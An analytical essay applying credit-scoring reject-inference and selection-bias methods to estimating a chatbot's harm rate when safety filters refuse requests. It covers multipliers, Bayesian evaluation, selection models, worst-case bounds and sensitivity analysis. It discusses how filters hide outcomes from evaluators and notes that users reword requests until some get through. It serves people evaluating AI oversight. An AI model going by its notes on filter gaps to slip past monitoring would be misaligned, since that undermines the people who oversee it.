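A lender can measure the multiplier if it knows how some rejected applicants would have repaid. Henley had such data from a mail-order company and grouped the applicants by the time since their last county court judgment. Among people with no judgment, 31% of accepted applicants and 75% of rejected ones were bad, a ratio of 2.4. Among people whose last judgment was 27 to 52 weeks old, the figures were 53% and 73%, a ratio of 1.4. Multiplying the second group's 53% by 2.4 would give an impossible default rate of more than 100%. The ratios would probably be smaller in bands based on a full credit score, since one characteristic leaves out much of what the company knew. But they suggest that using a single multiplier for every band is crude.

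In a safety log, the right multiplier also depends on what refused the request. For an input filter that reads only the logged text, it is 1 among identical requests, though it can be higher in a broad band where the filter refuses the worst ones. An output filter reads the response. In the earlier example of an output filter, 88.5% of the withheld responses were harmful, compared with 4.3% of those shown, so the multiplier was about 20. If a team used 3 as a cautious multiplier for every refusal, it could be much too high for the input filter and much too low for the output filter.

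Published figures are of limited use. Hu and colleagues' benchmark gives a ratio of about 1.9, but it compares all the prompts the input filter would have blocked with all the others, so the ratio partly reflects differences in topic between the two groups.

Using another system's outcomes would be closer to lending practice. Nguyen describes lenders that buy credit bureau data on how rejected applicants repaid other loans. Similarly, when a refused request falls back to a second model, the log contains that model's answer. But the borrower is the same person at both lenders, whereas the second model may be much more or less careful than the first.

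The most reliable source for the multiplier would be the operator's own system. The operator could grade a sample of withheld responses, or run the model on some blocked requests, and compare the harmful rate in each band with the rate for served requests. This would estimate the missing outcomes directly, so the operator would need the multiplier only for later months. Using it then would assume that neither the model nor the filter had changed in a way that affected the ratio.

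### Bayesian evaluation

Most of these methods were designed to improve a scorecard. Kozodoi and colleagues also propose a method for measuring a scorecard's performance on all applicants, which is closer to what a safety evaluator needs. They call it Bayesian evaluation. It works as follows:

1. Give each rejected applicant a probability of default, called the prior.
2. Use these probabilities to draw a random outcome for each rejected applicant.
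3. Calculate the performance measure on everyone, using real outcomes for accepted applicants and drawn outcomes for rejected ones.
4. Repeat the draws and average the results, stopping when the average barely changes or after a set number of rounds.

For a simple harm rate, the random draws are unnecessary because their average converges to the observed number of harmful responses plus the sum of the priors, all divided by the number of requests. If the priors are the served rates in each band, the estimate for the invented log is 0.45%, the same as with fuzzy augmentation. If the priors are three times those rates, the estimate is 0.89%, the same as with parceling.

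The draws are more useful for measures that a simple sum cannot give, such as how well a scorecard ranks applicants by risk. A safety team might want to know what share of all potentially harmful responses its refusals prevented. In the invented log, that share would be about 49% with the first set of priors and 74% with the second.

Despite the method's name, the data never update the prior. The variation between rounds can also mislead, because it reflects only the random draws. With the first set of priors, about 95% of rounds would give a harm rate between 0.42% and 0.48%, and this range would be just as narrow if the priors were badly wrong.

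For Bayesian evaluation, Kozodoi and colleagues recommend using records of accepted and rejected applicants from the same period, in the proportions in which they applied. To follow this recommendation, a chatbot developer would need to keep refused requests as well as served ones. This raises privacy questions, which Kozodoi and colleagues discuss for lenders.

### The filter's own score as a prior

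Kozodoi and colleagues suggest taking the prior from the scores the lender used to make its decisions, and report that even a noisy prior gave better estimates than ignoring the rejects. The equivalent for a safety team is the risk score from the classifier that blocked the requests.

A credit score estimates the chance of default, which is the outcome the lender wants to predict. An input classifier's score usually rates the request, but the model may decline a dangerous request or answer it safely. In Hu and colleagues' unfiltered test, only 30 of the 622 prompts that the filter would have blocked led to harmful responses. A prior of 50% for each of those prompts would have predicted 311.

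The analyst can detect this kind of error by checking the scores against served requests. Suppose the classifier's average score in the invented log is 0.02 in the low band, 0.3 in the middle band and 0.8 in the high band. Using these scores directly as priors gives an estimate of 2,060 harmful responses among the refused requests and an overall rate of 2.29%. But graders found that only 10% of served responses in the high band were harmful, far below the 80% implied by the score. If the analyst adjusts the scores to match the served rates in all three bands, the priors become 0.1%, 2% and 10%, and the overall estimate returns to 0.45%. Using the adjusted scores is equivalent to extrapolation, so the analyst still cannot tell whether refused requests were worse than served ones with the same score.

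Using the score is also circular, because the score determined which outcomes are missing. Graders can find the mistake when the classifier underrates a dangerous request, because the system answers it. But when the classifier overrates a harmless request, the system refuses it, and the prior counts the refusal as harm prevented. Such overrating can be common. In Jordan's test of Claude Opus 5, most of the prompts that the input classifier blocked were labeled benign. In the invented log, using the unadjusted scores would make the refusals appear to have prevented 90% of all harmful responses, mainly because the classifier rated the refused requests as dangerous.

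An output filter's score is a better starting point because the filter rates the response. However, graders who see only released responses cannot check the score's accuracy for responses above the blocking threshold.

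## Tests on loans granted to people who would normally be refused

A proper test of reject inference requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which a lender can learn only by lending to them. A few lenders have done so, either by accepting almost everyone for a time or by approving a random sample. Researchers can check each method's estimates against these lenders' repayment records.

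### A lender that accepted almost everyone

A British credit supplier occasionally accepted virtually every applicant and recorded which ones it would normally have refused. Banasik, Crook and Thomas analysed these records in *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (2003). Crook and Banasik (2004), *Credit scoring, augmentation and lean models* (2005) and Banasik and Crook (2007) used them again. The sample has 12,208 applicants, of whom 34.6% counted as bad, meaning that the supplier sent their account to debt recovery within 12 months.

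At the supplier's normal threshold, a model trained only on the applicants the supplier would have accepted predicted everyone's repayment as well as a model trained on all applicants, so reject inference had nothing to improve. Banasik and Crook think this is because the threshold was generous. The supplier would have accepted two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out bad, so the training data already included plenty of bad borrowers.

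The researchers therefore simulated stricter lenders. They fitted an acceptance rule to the 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants, and split the ranking into five bands of nearly equal size. The bad rate rose from 10.8% in the top band to 55.1% in the bottom one. They then treated only the top band as accepted, then the top two, and so on, and tested each resulting model on 3,222 applicants from all five bands. The table shows the share of those applicants that each model classified correctly, as reported in the 2007 paper.

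| Treated as accepted | Bad rate among them | No correction | Cut-off corrected | Reweighting | Selection model | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 10.8% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 56.8% |
| Top 40% | 15.1% | 70.6% | 72.8% | 68.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Top 60% | 21.6% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Top 80% | 28.0% | 72.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.5% | 72.7% |

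A model trained on all five bands classified 73.7% of applicants correctly, 3.5 points more than the strictest lender's model. Accepting everyone would have been correct for 66.6%. The strictest lender would not have noticed its model's shortfall, because the model classified 89.3% of test applicants from the lender's own band correctly.

Most of the shortfall came from not knowing what share of applicants were bad. The strictest lender chose its cut-off, the score that separates predicted good risks from predicted bad ones, to suit a population in which 10.8% were bad, but the true figure was 33.4%. Correcting the cut-off to match the true figure recovered 2.4 of the 3.5 points without any information about which rejected applicants were bad. This overall bad rate is the equivalent of the figure that a safety evaluator is trying to estimate.

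Neither reject inference method helped much. Reweighting made the models worse for the two strictest lenders and slightly better for the most generous one. The selection model, which fits acceptance and repayment jointly, changed accuracy by less than half a point. It can help only if something missing from the data affects both acceptance and repayment. Here the estimated correlation between their unexplained parts was between −0.10 and −0.01, never distinguishable from zero. When Banasik and Crook applied both methods to the top band, the estimated correlation was −0.99 and accuracy fell below that of accepting everyone.

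The earlier papers reached similar conclusions. The 2003 study found a slight gain from the selection model, and the 2004 and 2005 studies found that reweighting made predictions worse. But all four papers used the same applicants, so together they count as only one piece of evidence.

Banasik and Crook's published counts can be used to test how well reweighting estimates the overall bad rate, though they did not try to estimate it themselves. For the weighting experiment described earlier, they sorted applicants into 15 groups by predicted chance of acceptance and listed how many accepted applicants in each group were good and bad. Weighting each group's accepted applicants up to the size of the group gives an overall bad rate of 14.6%. The rate among accepted applicants was 10.8% and the true overall rate was 33.4%, so reweighting closed about a sixth of the gap.

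Most of the error comes from the lowest group, in which 37 accepted applicants, six of them bad, stood for 4,641 people. Chance in so small a group cannot explain the whole error, because even if the group's bad rate were 31%, the top of a 95% interval, the overall estimate would be only about 25%. The remaining error is what we would expect from the failure of positivity.

### A random sample of microloans

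Kozodoi and colleagues (*European Journal of Operational Research*, 2025) ran the most detailed test. They used records of small consumer loans that the company Monedo issued in Spain between 2013 and 2019, with 2,409 pieces of information about each application. A borrower counted as bad after missing payments for at least three consecutive months.

| Group | Applications | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|
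| Accepted by the scorecard | 39,579 | 39% |
| Rejected by the scorecard | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved at random, without scoring | 1,967 | 66% |

Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants had been bad, the bad rate among accepted and rejected applicants combined would have been 58%, well below the 66% in the random sample. The most likely explanation is that the file holds only some of the rejections. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's usual acceptance rate at 20% to 40%, but 69% of the scored applications in the file were accepted. A change in the mix of applicants over the years could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, no method of inferring outcomes could have recovered the 66% from this file without knowing the true share of rejections. Similarly, a safety log that omits some refused requests can't give a reliable overall rate unless the true share of refusals is known.

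Kozodoi and colleagues instead asked how well each method could predict a new scorecard's performance on the random sample. They used four measures:

- The *AUC* is the chance that the scorecard ranks a random bad applicant as riskier than a random good one.
- The *partial AUC* covers only the part of the ranking that matters to a selective lender.
- The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.
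- The *accepted bad rate* is the share of bad risks among the applicants the scorecard would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

The next table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of each method's predictions, so lower is better.

| Evaluation method | AUC | Partial AUC | Brier score | Accepted bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring rejects | 0.123 | 0.098 | 0.031 | 3.6 points |
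| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.035 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust | n/a | n/a | 0.051 | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.007 | 1.3 points |

Bayesian evaluation, which draws outcomes for the rejects from assumed probabilities, was clearly the best method. Reweighting was no better overall than ignoring the rejects. Of the four measures, the accepted bad rate is closest to a harm rate, but it describes only the applicants with the safest scorecard ratings. The lender's records cover these applicants best, so the 1.3-point error does not show that the method could estimate the bad rate among all applicants.

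The doubly robust method's poor result is a reason to distrust the version tested, more than doubly robust estimation in general. Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt the method to credit data, and their version differs from the standard formula. It averages weighted errors, using actual errors for accepted applicants and predicted errors for rejected ones, but has no term that corrects the predictions. When estimating the accepted bad rate, it also turns every prediction into a yes or a no.

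### Which methods trained better scorecards

Kozodoi and colleagues also used each method to train a scorecard and tested the scorecards on the random sample. The average rank in the table covers all four measures.

| Training method | AUC | Accepted bad rate | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% | 1.72 |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% | 3.83 |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% | 3.91 |
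| Heckman selection model, two-step | 0.803 | 23.8% | 4.03 |
| Ignoring rejects | 0.798 | 23.9% | 4.12 |
| Hard-cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% | 4.84 |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% | 5.69 |
| Bivariate probit selection model | 0.744 | 30.2% | 8.53 |
| Bias-removing autoencoder | 0.730 | 30.6% | 8.77 |
| Labelling all rejects bad | 0.668 | 31.4% | 9.56 |

Only four of the nine methods ranked above ignoring the rejects, three of them by very little. Kozodoi and colleagues designed the top-ranked method. The 100 trials behind each figure all reused the same 1,967 random loans, so a second random sample could change the order of the methods in the middle of the table.

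Parceling came second with a multiplier of 1, which Kozodoi and colleagues selected after trying 1, 2 and 3. That multiplier treats rejected and accepted applicants in the same band as equally risky, so the result doesn't support assuming that rejects are worse than similar accepted applicants. The results of reweighting depended heavily on how they estimated the weights. Of the ten versions they tried, four lowered the accepted bad rate and six raised it. A lender without a random sample would have had no reliable way to tell which versions lowered it.

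Correcting the evaluation was worth more than correcting the training. In an illustration where loans averaged $375 and half the money was lost on each default, Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that better evaluation would add $29.27 of profit per loan, compared with $2.97 for better training.

### Simulations from ignorable to non-ignorable data

Kozodoi and colleagues used simulated data, so they knew every outcome and could control how outcomes came to be missing from the lender's records. They created a population in which 70% of applicants were bad and a lender that accepted 15% of each batch, retraining its scorecard as repayments came in. At first the scorecard used all the relevant features, so ignorability held. The bad rate among accepted applicants, estimated from the lender's own records, was 1.4%, but the true rate was 21%.

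Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error from 20.1 points to 9.3, which is still large given that ignorability held. The remaining error seems to come from the assumed probabilities for the rejects, because the method was accurate at every acceptance rate when the researchers gave it the correct probabilities. The assumed ones came from a model of accepted applicants, which had to extrapolate to people quite unlike them.

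Kozodoi and colleagues generated three features and hid one from the scorecard to make the data non-ignorable. They then used the hidden feature to override a growing share of the lender's decisions, as a loan officer with private information might. Estimates that ignored rejects stayed about 21 points too low on average, and the adapted doubly robust method was off by more than 10 points. Bayesian evaluation became less accurate as the overrides increased but remained the closest throughout.

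The Heckman model, designed for non-ignorable data, produced poor scorecards when there were few overrides. It outperformed bias-aware self-learning only when overrides affected more than about 20% of applications. The better choice therefore depended on how much hidden information had influenced the decisions, which a lender cannot determine from its records.

The hidden feature was also the least informative of the three. Its average differed by 0.5 between good and bad applicants, compared with 2 and 1 for the visible features. The simulations therefore do not cover selection as strong as a chatbot's output filter applies.

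### Accepted cases as a guide to everyone

An evaluator without a random sample may not be able to choose between methods by testing them on accepted cases. Kozodoi and colleagues tested this in an earlier paper, from 2019, using the same lender's data. They trained scorecards with many different settings and ranked them by AUC, once on accepted applicants and once on the random sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, and among 28 versions of self-learning it was −0.001.

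These were variants of similar models, so they may have differed too little to rank easily on any data. But testing on accepted applicants was also misleading about a plainly poor method, which was to label every rejected applicant as bad. This raised the AUC on accepted applicants from 0.730 to 0.733 but lowered it on the random sample from 0.801 to 0.680.

Kozodoi and colleagues proposed a substitute measure called "kickout", which compares the applicants a scorecard would accept before and after reject inference. A method scores higher if the applicants it displaces are borrowers known to be bad rather than borrowers known to be good. Kickout's correlation with performance on the random sample was 0.41, so it predicts that performance only loosely.

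Ehrhardt and colleagues tested reject inference on three portfolios from Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, one with about 200,000 loans and two with about 30,000 each. They had no outcomes for real rejects, so they raised the cut-off and treated some financed borrowers as rejected. No method was consistently better than ignoring the rejects, and the best one varied with the portfolio and the rejection rate. They advise using only financed loans unless the lender has substantial information about the rejects or about how it chose among applicants.

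Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, reviewed earlier work and found no study in which reweighting had brought a significant improvement. Four of the studies they cite used the British sample described above. Another, Verstraeten and Van den Poel's *The Impact of Sample Bias on Consumer Credit Scoring Performance and Profitability*, had outcomes for some of the rejects. However, Marshall, Tang and Milne (2010) found that approval and repayment were correlated at a major UK retail bank, and that allowing for this improved forecasts by an economically significant amount. Selection models may therefore help lenders whose decisions rely on information missing from the data.

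### How far the lending evidence applies to chatbots

Most of these tests measured how well a scorecard ranks or classifies applicants, but selection can distort an estimated rate much more than a ranking. In the British data, discarding four-fifths of the applicants lowered the AUC only from 0.805 to 0.782, but it lowered the measured bad rate from 33.4% to 10.8%. In *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia used US credit bureau records and found that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affected the accuracy of forecasts. So even if reject inference rarely improves scorecards, a safety evaluator who needs an overall harm rate can't ignore the refused requests.

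However, there is little evidence that any method can recover a rate. Reweighting failed badly on the British counts, and Bayesian evaluation succeeded at one lender, Monedo, on a measure restricted to the safest applicants. Both settings were also fairly favourable to the methods. The British researchers' acceptance rule left almost no correlation for a selection model to estimate, and Monedo approved loans automatically, so Kozodoi and colleagues suspected that its data were close to ignorable. Unlike output filters, input filters that read only the logged request may resemble these lenders.

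Harmful responses are also much rarer than defaults. Monedo's 1,967 random loans included about 1,300 bad ones, enough to estimate the bad rate to within about two percentage points. If 0.45% of a chatbot's responses were harmful, a random sample of the same size would contain about nine harmful ones, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.2% to 0.9%. Collecting 1,300 harmful responses would take about 290,000 requests. The smallest error in the Monedo test, 1.3 percentage points, would be nearly three times the harm rate, though a method's errors might well shrink when the rate is lower.

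The Crédit Agricole portfolios are closer to this situation, with bad rates of about 2% to 6%. Even with these portfolios, Ehrhardt and colleagues had to stop raising the cut-off when about half the applicants remained, partly because too few bad borrowers were left to train on. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, bias-aware self-learning helped most when 2% to 5% of accepted applicants were bad, and helped less when bad applicants were rarer.

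A complete chat log leaves out less than a loan file does, but free text is harder to compare than a table. Monedo's 2,409 features were already enough to make some methods of estimating weights too noisy to be useful. The autoencoder, which compresses the features into a shorter description, lost so much information that scorecards built with it did worse than ones that ignored the rejects. A text embedding is also a compressed description, and it may lose the details of wording that separate a harmless request from a dangerous one.

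Finally, these tests assume that people apply in much the same way whatever the lender does. The simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues draw every new batch of applicants from the same population. Loan applicants may adjust their answers after a rejection, but chatbot users can try a new wording within seconds, and many do in Kireyev's data. An accurate correction could therefore stop working once users discover which wordings get through, even if the model and filter stay the same.

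## Selection models, bounds and sensitivity analysis

The 0.45% estimate for the invented log assumes that refused requests would have turned out like served ones in the same risk band. An analyst who doubts this can fit a selection model, which estimates from the log how far the two groups differ, or calculate the harm rate under a range of possible differences.

### Two equations with correlated errors

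The economist James Heckman published the best-known selection model in 1979. It has one equation for selection and another for the outcome. The usual version for yes-or-no outcomes is the bivariate probit, which Chen and Åstebro (2011), in *Bound and collapse Bayesian reject inference for credit scoring*, set out for loans. For a chatbot it would be:

served if γ′Z + ε₁ > 0

harmful if β′X + ε₂ > 0 (observed only if served)

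*Z* and *X* are recorded features of the request, and γ and β are weights the analyst estimates. The errors ε₁ and ε₂ stand for everything the record omits. The model assumes that they follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, ignorability holds. If ρ is negative, requests that the system refused for unrecorded reasons were also more likely to produce harm.

The high-risk band of the invented log shows how much the estimate depends on ρ. The system served 10% of the band's 2,000 requests, and 10% of the served responses were harmful. Every row of this table fits both percentages exactly. The last column assumes that ignorability holds in the other two bands.

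| ρ | Harmful rate among refused | Harmful responses if all 2,000 were served | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1% | 43 | 0.29% |
| 0 | 10% | 200 | 0.45% |
| −0.5 | 43% | 794 | 1.04% |

The analyst cannot determine ρ from one band, which gives only two figures for three unknowns: the chance of service, the harm rate and ρ. The analyst therefore has to combine bands, assuming that ρ is the same in all of them and that harm follows a particular curve as risk rises. Any departure from that curve among served requests is then treated as evidence of selection. If the true curve has a different shape, the estimate of ρ will be wrong, and the analyst cannot detect the error from the log.

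Heckman's original version, for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, has the same weakness. The analyst first predicts selection, then adds a correction term to the outcome equation:

λ = φ(γ′Z) / Φ(γ′Z)

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. λ is nearly a straight line over much of its range, so if *Z* and *X* contain the same features, the analyst can hardly separate the correction from the features' ordinary effects.

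Chen and Åstebro warn that such models can have large regions in which very different parameter values fit about equally well. In a later paper, *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference* (2005), they write that research on Heckman's model in lending "shows little promise", which agrees with most of the loan tests described earlier.

### A filter threshold varied at random

The shape of the errors matters much less if *Z* includes what economists call an instrumental variable, which here is something that affects refusal but has no other connection with the outcome. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) give the examples of quirks in the timing of changes to US states' banking rules, and the day of the week a patient arrives at a hospital.

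A chatbot operator could create an instrumental variable by randomly varying a filter's threshold across its traffic. The model does not receive the threshold, so the threshold cannot affect how the model would respond to a given request.

For example, suppose the operator randomly assigns high-band requests to a strict setting, which serves 10% of them, or a loose one, which serves 50%. Under ignorability, the harmful rate among served responses would be the same at both settings. If it is 10% at the strict setting and 25% at the loose one, the filter must be selecting on something related to harm. Out of every 100 requests, the strict setting serves 10, with one harmful response, and the loose setting serves 50, with 12.5 harmful responses. The 40 extra requests therefore account for 11.5 harmful responses, a rate of about 29%. This calculation assumes only that the loose setting serves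 every request the strict one would, which is true if the settings are two thresholds on the same score. It does not require a normal distribution.

Users' reactions could spoil the comparison. Someone refused at the strict setting may reword the request and try again, so the two settings will soon receive different requests. An analyst could avoid this by comparing only each user's first request, but would then learn little about persistent attackers. Another drawback, shared with the lottery that Choe and colleagues propose, is that real users receive responses the operator would normally block.

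### Judges who differ in leniency

Researchers who study bail have used a natural version of this experiment. A US court can observe whether a defendant misses a trial date only if a judge releases the defendant first. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this difficulty, the selective labels problem, as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) notes that judges probably use information missing from the records, so a model of released defendants may be badly wrong about detained ones. But many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more defendants than others, so the assigned judge can serve as the instrumental variable.

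Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction, described in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants. To see how an algorithm would perform at a release rate of 80%, the researcher starts with the defendants that judge released and removes those the algorithm rates as riskiest, until 80% of the judge's original caseload remains. The researcher then compares the failures in this group with the failures among defendants released by a judge who releases 80%. Every defendant in the comparison has a known outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic, but reports that both Lakkaraju and colleagues and a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues used it to show that algorithms could outperform some judges.

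Contraction cannot evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. A safety team could use it to test whether a new filter would let through less harm than the current one at the same refusal rate, but not to estimate how the model would behave with no filter.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) is more relevant to that question because it estimates the average risk of all defendants. The economists imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases almost everyone. If cases are randomly assigned to judges, the misconduct rate among the defendants this judge releases would be close to the rate for all defendants. If no such judge exists, the researcher plots the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against that judge's release rate, and extends the line to a release rate of 100%.

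Arnold and colleagues used this method to show that an algorithm trained on New York City cases would recommend release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studies the judges themselves and attributes two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the disparate impact of their decisions. The method requires the extended line to have the right shape, but it does not require lenient judges to release everyone whom strict judges would.

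The shape of the line matters more when we extrapolate further. New York judges release 73% of defendants on average, whereas the loose setting in the filter example serves only half of the high band. Among served requests, 10% are harmful when 10% of the band is served, and 25% are harmful when 50% is served. A straight line through these two points predicts that 44% would be harmful if every request were served. But if the remaining half were only as harmful as the extra 40% served under the loose setting, the rate would be 27%. A third or fourth threshold would help show whether the line bends, but no experiment can settle what happens beyond the loosest setting the operator is willing to use.

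*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with cases that nobody would accept, such as defendants whom the law makes ineligible for bail. It treats consistent rejection by several experts as evidence of a bad outcome, if their agreement seems to come from expertise. Doing the same with safety filters would be risky, because filters trained on similar data may share the same mistakes, and a model may respond harmlessly to a request that every filter would block. In Hu and colleagues' unfiltered test, most of the prompts that the filter would have blocked got harmless responses.

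### Worst-case bounds

The econometrician Charles Manski developed a way to analyse missing outcomes without assuming anything about why they are missing. The analyst calculates the harm rate twice, first as if no refused request would have led to harm and then as if every one would have.

| Risk band | Harmful responses observed | Refused | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
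| Low | 89 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.21% |
| Middle | 120 | 2,000 | 1.5% | 26.5% |
| High | 20 | 1,800 | 1% | 91% |
| All | 229 | 4,800 | 0.23% | 5.03% |

If the grading is correct, the true rate for the invented log must lie between 0.23% and 5.03%. The width of this range equals the refusal rate, 4.8%, so a log ten times as long would give the same range.

A random threshold narrows worst-case bounds without extrapolation. At the loose setting in the filter example, 12.5 of every 100 high-band requests are known to produce harm and 50 have unknown outcomes. The band's harm rate is therefore between 12.5% and 62.5%, compared with 1% to 91% at the strict setting alone.

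An analyst can also make an assumption weaker than ignorability, such as that refused requests would have been at least as harmful as served ones in the same band. This raises the lower bound to 0.45%, the estimate under ignorability, and leaves the upper bound at 5.03%. The assumption is reasonable if the filter detects dangers that the bands miss. It could fail if the filter mostly reacts to alarming words in innocent requests, as it may have done in Jordan's test of Claude Opus 5.

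Rambachan and colleagues show how to get bounds from a proxy, a related outcome that is available for everyone, such as default on a credit card as a proxy for default on a mortgage. A chatbot operator could send both served and refused requests to a second model and grade its responses. Suppose the two models' responses get the same grade on 80% of served high-band requests, and the second model's responses are harmful for 15% of the refused ones. If the agreement rate is also 80% among refused requests, the first model's harmful rate there can be at most 35%, which is 15% plus the 20% on which the models disagree. It must also be at least 5%, because the second model's harmful responses can account for at most 15 of the 20 points of disagreement, and in the other 5 the first model's response must be the harmful one. These bounds depend on the agreement rate being the same for served and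 refused requests, which the operator cannot confirm from the log.

Recent research has not removed the need for such assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only ranges when decision-makers see more than the records contain, and it obtains single estimates only by assuming both ignorability and positivity.

### Break-even analysis

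Instead of asking for the harm rate, an analyst can ask how bad the refused requests would have to be to change a decision. Rambachan and colleagues write the harm rate for requests with record *x* as

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x, served) + P(refused | x) · δ(x)

where δ(x) is the difference in harm rate between refused and served requests with that record. The analyst then sets limits on δ(x). Worst-case bounds use the widest possible limits, and ignorability sets δ(x) to zero. Between these extremes, the analyst can assume that the refused rate lies within certain multiples of the served rate, which turns parceling's single multiplier into a range.

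In the invented log, the parceling formula 229 + 221*m* gives the total number of harmful responses for a multiplier *m*. The overall rate reaches 1% when this total is 1,000, so the break-even multiplier is 771/221, or about 3.5.

| Limit on overall harm rate | Break-even multiplier | Implied harm rate among refused high-band requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 1% | 3.5 | 35% |
| 2% | 8.0 | 80% |

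The last column is often easier to judge than the multiplier, because people who know the filter may have a view on whether a third of the refused high-band requests would have produced harm. A break-even multiplier of 3.5 would not be reassuring for the output filter described earlier, whose multiplier was about 20.

Rambachan and colleagues apply the same idea to personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. An analysis that ignored hidden differences would suggest that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants. They calculate the "breakdown" level of hidden selection at which this accuracy gap would disappear, and leave readers to judge whether that level is plausible. Varying the assumption about hidden selection also changed which applicants counted as high-risk, which could greatly affect who would get credit.

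### Rosenbaum's sensitivity parameter

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's method starts from the decision to refuse. His parameter Γ (gamma) limits how much any hidden factor can change the odds of refusal. For any two requests *i* and *j* with identical records,

1/Γ ≤ (odds of refusing *i*) / (odds of refusing *j*) ≤ Γ

When Γ is 1, no hidden factor affects refusal, so ignorability holds. The worst case for a given Γ is a hidden factor that perfectly matches the outcome, so that requests that would produce harmful responses have Γ times the odds of being refused as requests that would produce harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm among refused requests are then Γ times the odds among served ones.

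In the high band, the odds of harm among served requests are 1 to 9. If Γ is 3, the odds among refused requests can be at most 3 to 9, which is a rate of 25%. The same calculation in every band gives an overall harm rate between 0.31% and 0.80%. The upper limit passes 1% when Γ reaches about 4.5. A multiplier on the odds, unlike one on the rate, can never produce a rate above 100%.

Kireyev found that a hidden factor would have to triple the odds of refusal to overturn some results, which is a break-even figure on this scale. Rambachan and colleagues object that limits on a hidden factor's influence are hard to choose when people made the decisions, because few researchers can say how much private information swayed a judge. They prefer to set limits on outcomes, and show that Rosenbaum's model implies such limits.

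Their objection is weaker for an automatic filter, since an operator can measure on a test set how often the filter blocks harmful and harmless text. The output filter in the earlier example blocked 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. The odds of refusal were therefore 9 to 1 for harmful responses and 1 to 19 for harmless ones, so Γ is 171. At this Γ, the upper limit for the invented log would be 3.6%.

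### Bound and collapse

Bound and collapse, a method that Chen and Åstebro adapted for lending, turns worst-case bounds back into a single estimate. The analyst first finds the lowest and highest possible bad rates in each score band, then uses an assumption about the missing outcomes to choose a point between them. If a band has *n* served requests, *n*₁ of them harmful, and *m* refused requests, the estimate is

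φ · (n₁ + m)/(n + m) + (1 − φ) · n₁/(n + m) = (n₁ + φm)/(n + m)

Here φ is the assumed chance that a refused request would have led to harm. The full version also includes a prior, which Chen and Åstebro set to zero in their tests. In the high band, the bounds are 1% and 91%, and the estimate is 10% if φ is 10% and 28% if φ is 30%. If the system refused the whole band, the bounds would be 0% and 100%, and the estimate would be φ.

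The result therefore depends on where φ comes from. Chen and Åstebro fit a straight line to the bad rates in the accepted bands and extend it to the rejected ones. When they have older records that include every applicant, they average the two sources with equal weight. They concede in a note to their 2011 version that "No theory exists on which model or data to use" for this step.

They tested the method on a 1993 survey of 4,589 small US firms, 20% of which had been at least 60 days late on a business debt in the previous three years. They hid the outcomes of the 38.5% of firms they had scored as riskiest, then measured how well each new model separated good firms from bad. Bound and collapse scored 0.332 (higher is better), compared with 0.314 for ignoring the rejects and 0.354 for a model that used every outcome. The bivariate probit did worst, at 0.257.

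This test was fairly easy for the method. The score came from a model fitted to all the firms, including those whose outcomes Chen and Åstebro then hid, so bad rates were almost certain to rise steadily with the score. Even so, the extended line predicted a bad rate of 41% for firms scoring around 500, when the true rate was 50%. When Chen and Åstebro applied the 1993 score to a 1998 survey and hid the outcomes of the riskiest third, bound and collapse did worse than ignoring the rejects. The firms its model would accept had a bad rate of 13.0%, compared with 12.6% for the model that ignored the rejects.

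Chen and Åstebro attribute the 1998 result to data that were partly missing at random. But they hid outcomes in both surveys by a cut-off on a recorded score, which satisfies ignorability and violates positivity. Their tests show how well a straight line can be extended into score bands with unobserved outcomes, but provide little evidence about hidden reasons for refusal.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

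A manager cannot tell from a range of 0.23% to 5.03% whether a system meets a 1% limit. If analysts report only such ranges, colleagues may ignore the ranges and use the unadjusted rate instead.

Worst-case bounds can still be enough for some decisions. In the invented example, the system would certainly meet a limit of 6% and fail one of 0.2%. The range also narrows as refusals become rarer. In Hu and colleagues' replay of production traffic, external filters blocked about 0.15% of inputs, so the range from those blocks alone would be about 0.15 percentage points wide. The model's own refusals would widen that range, and whether it is narrow enough depends on the limit.

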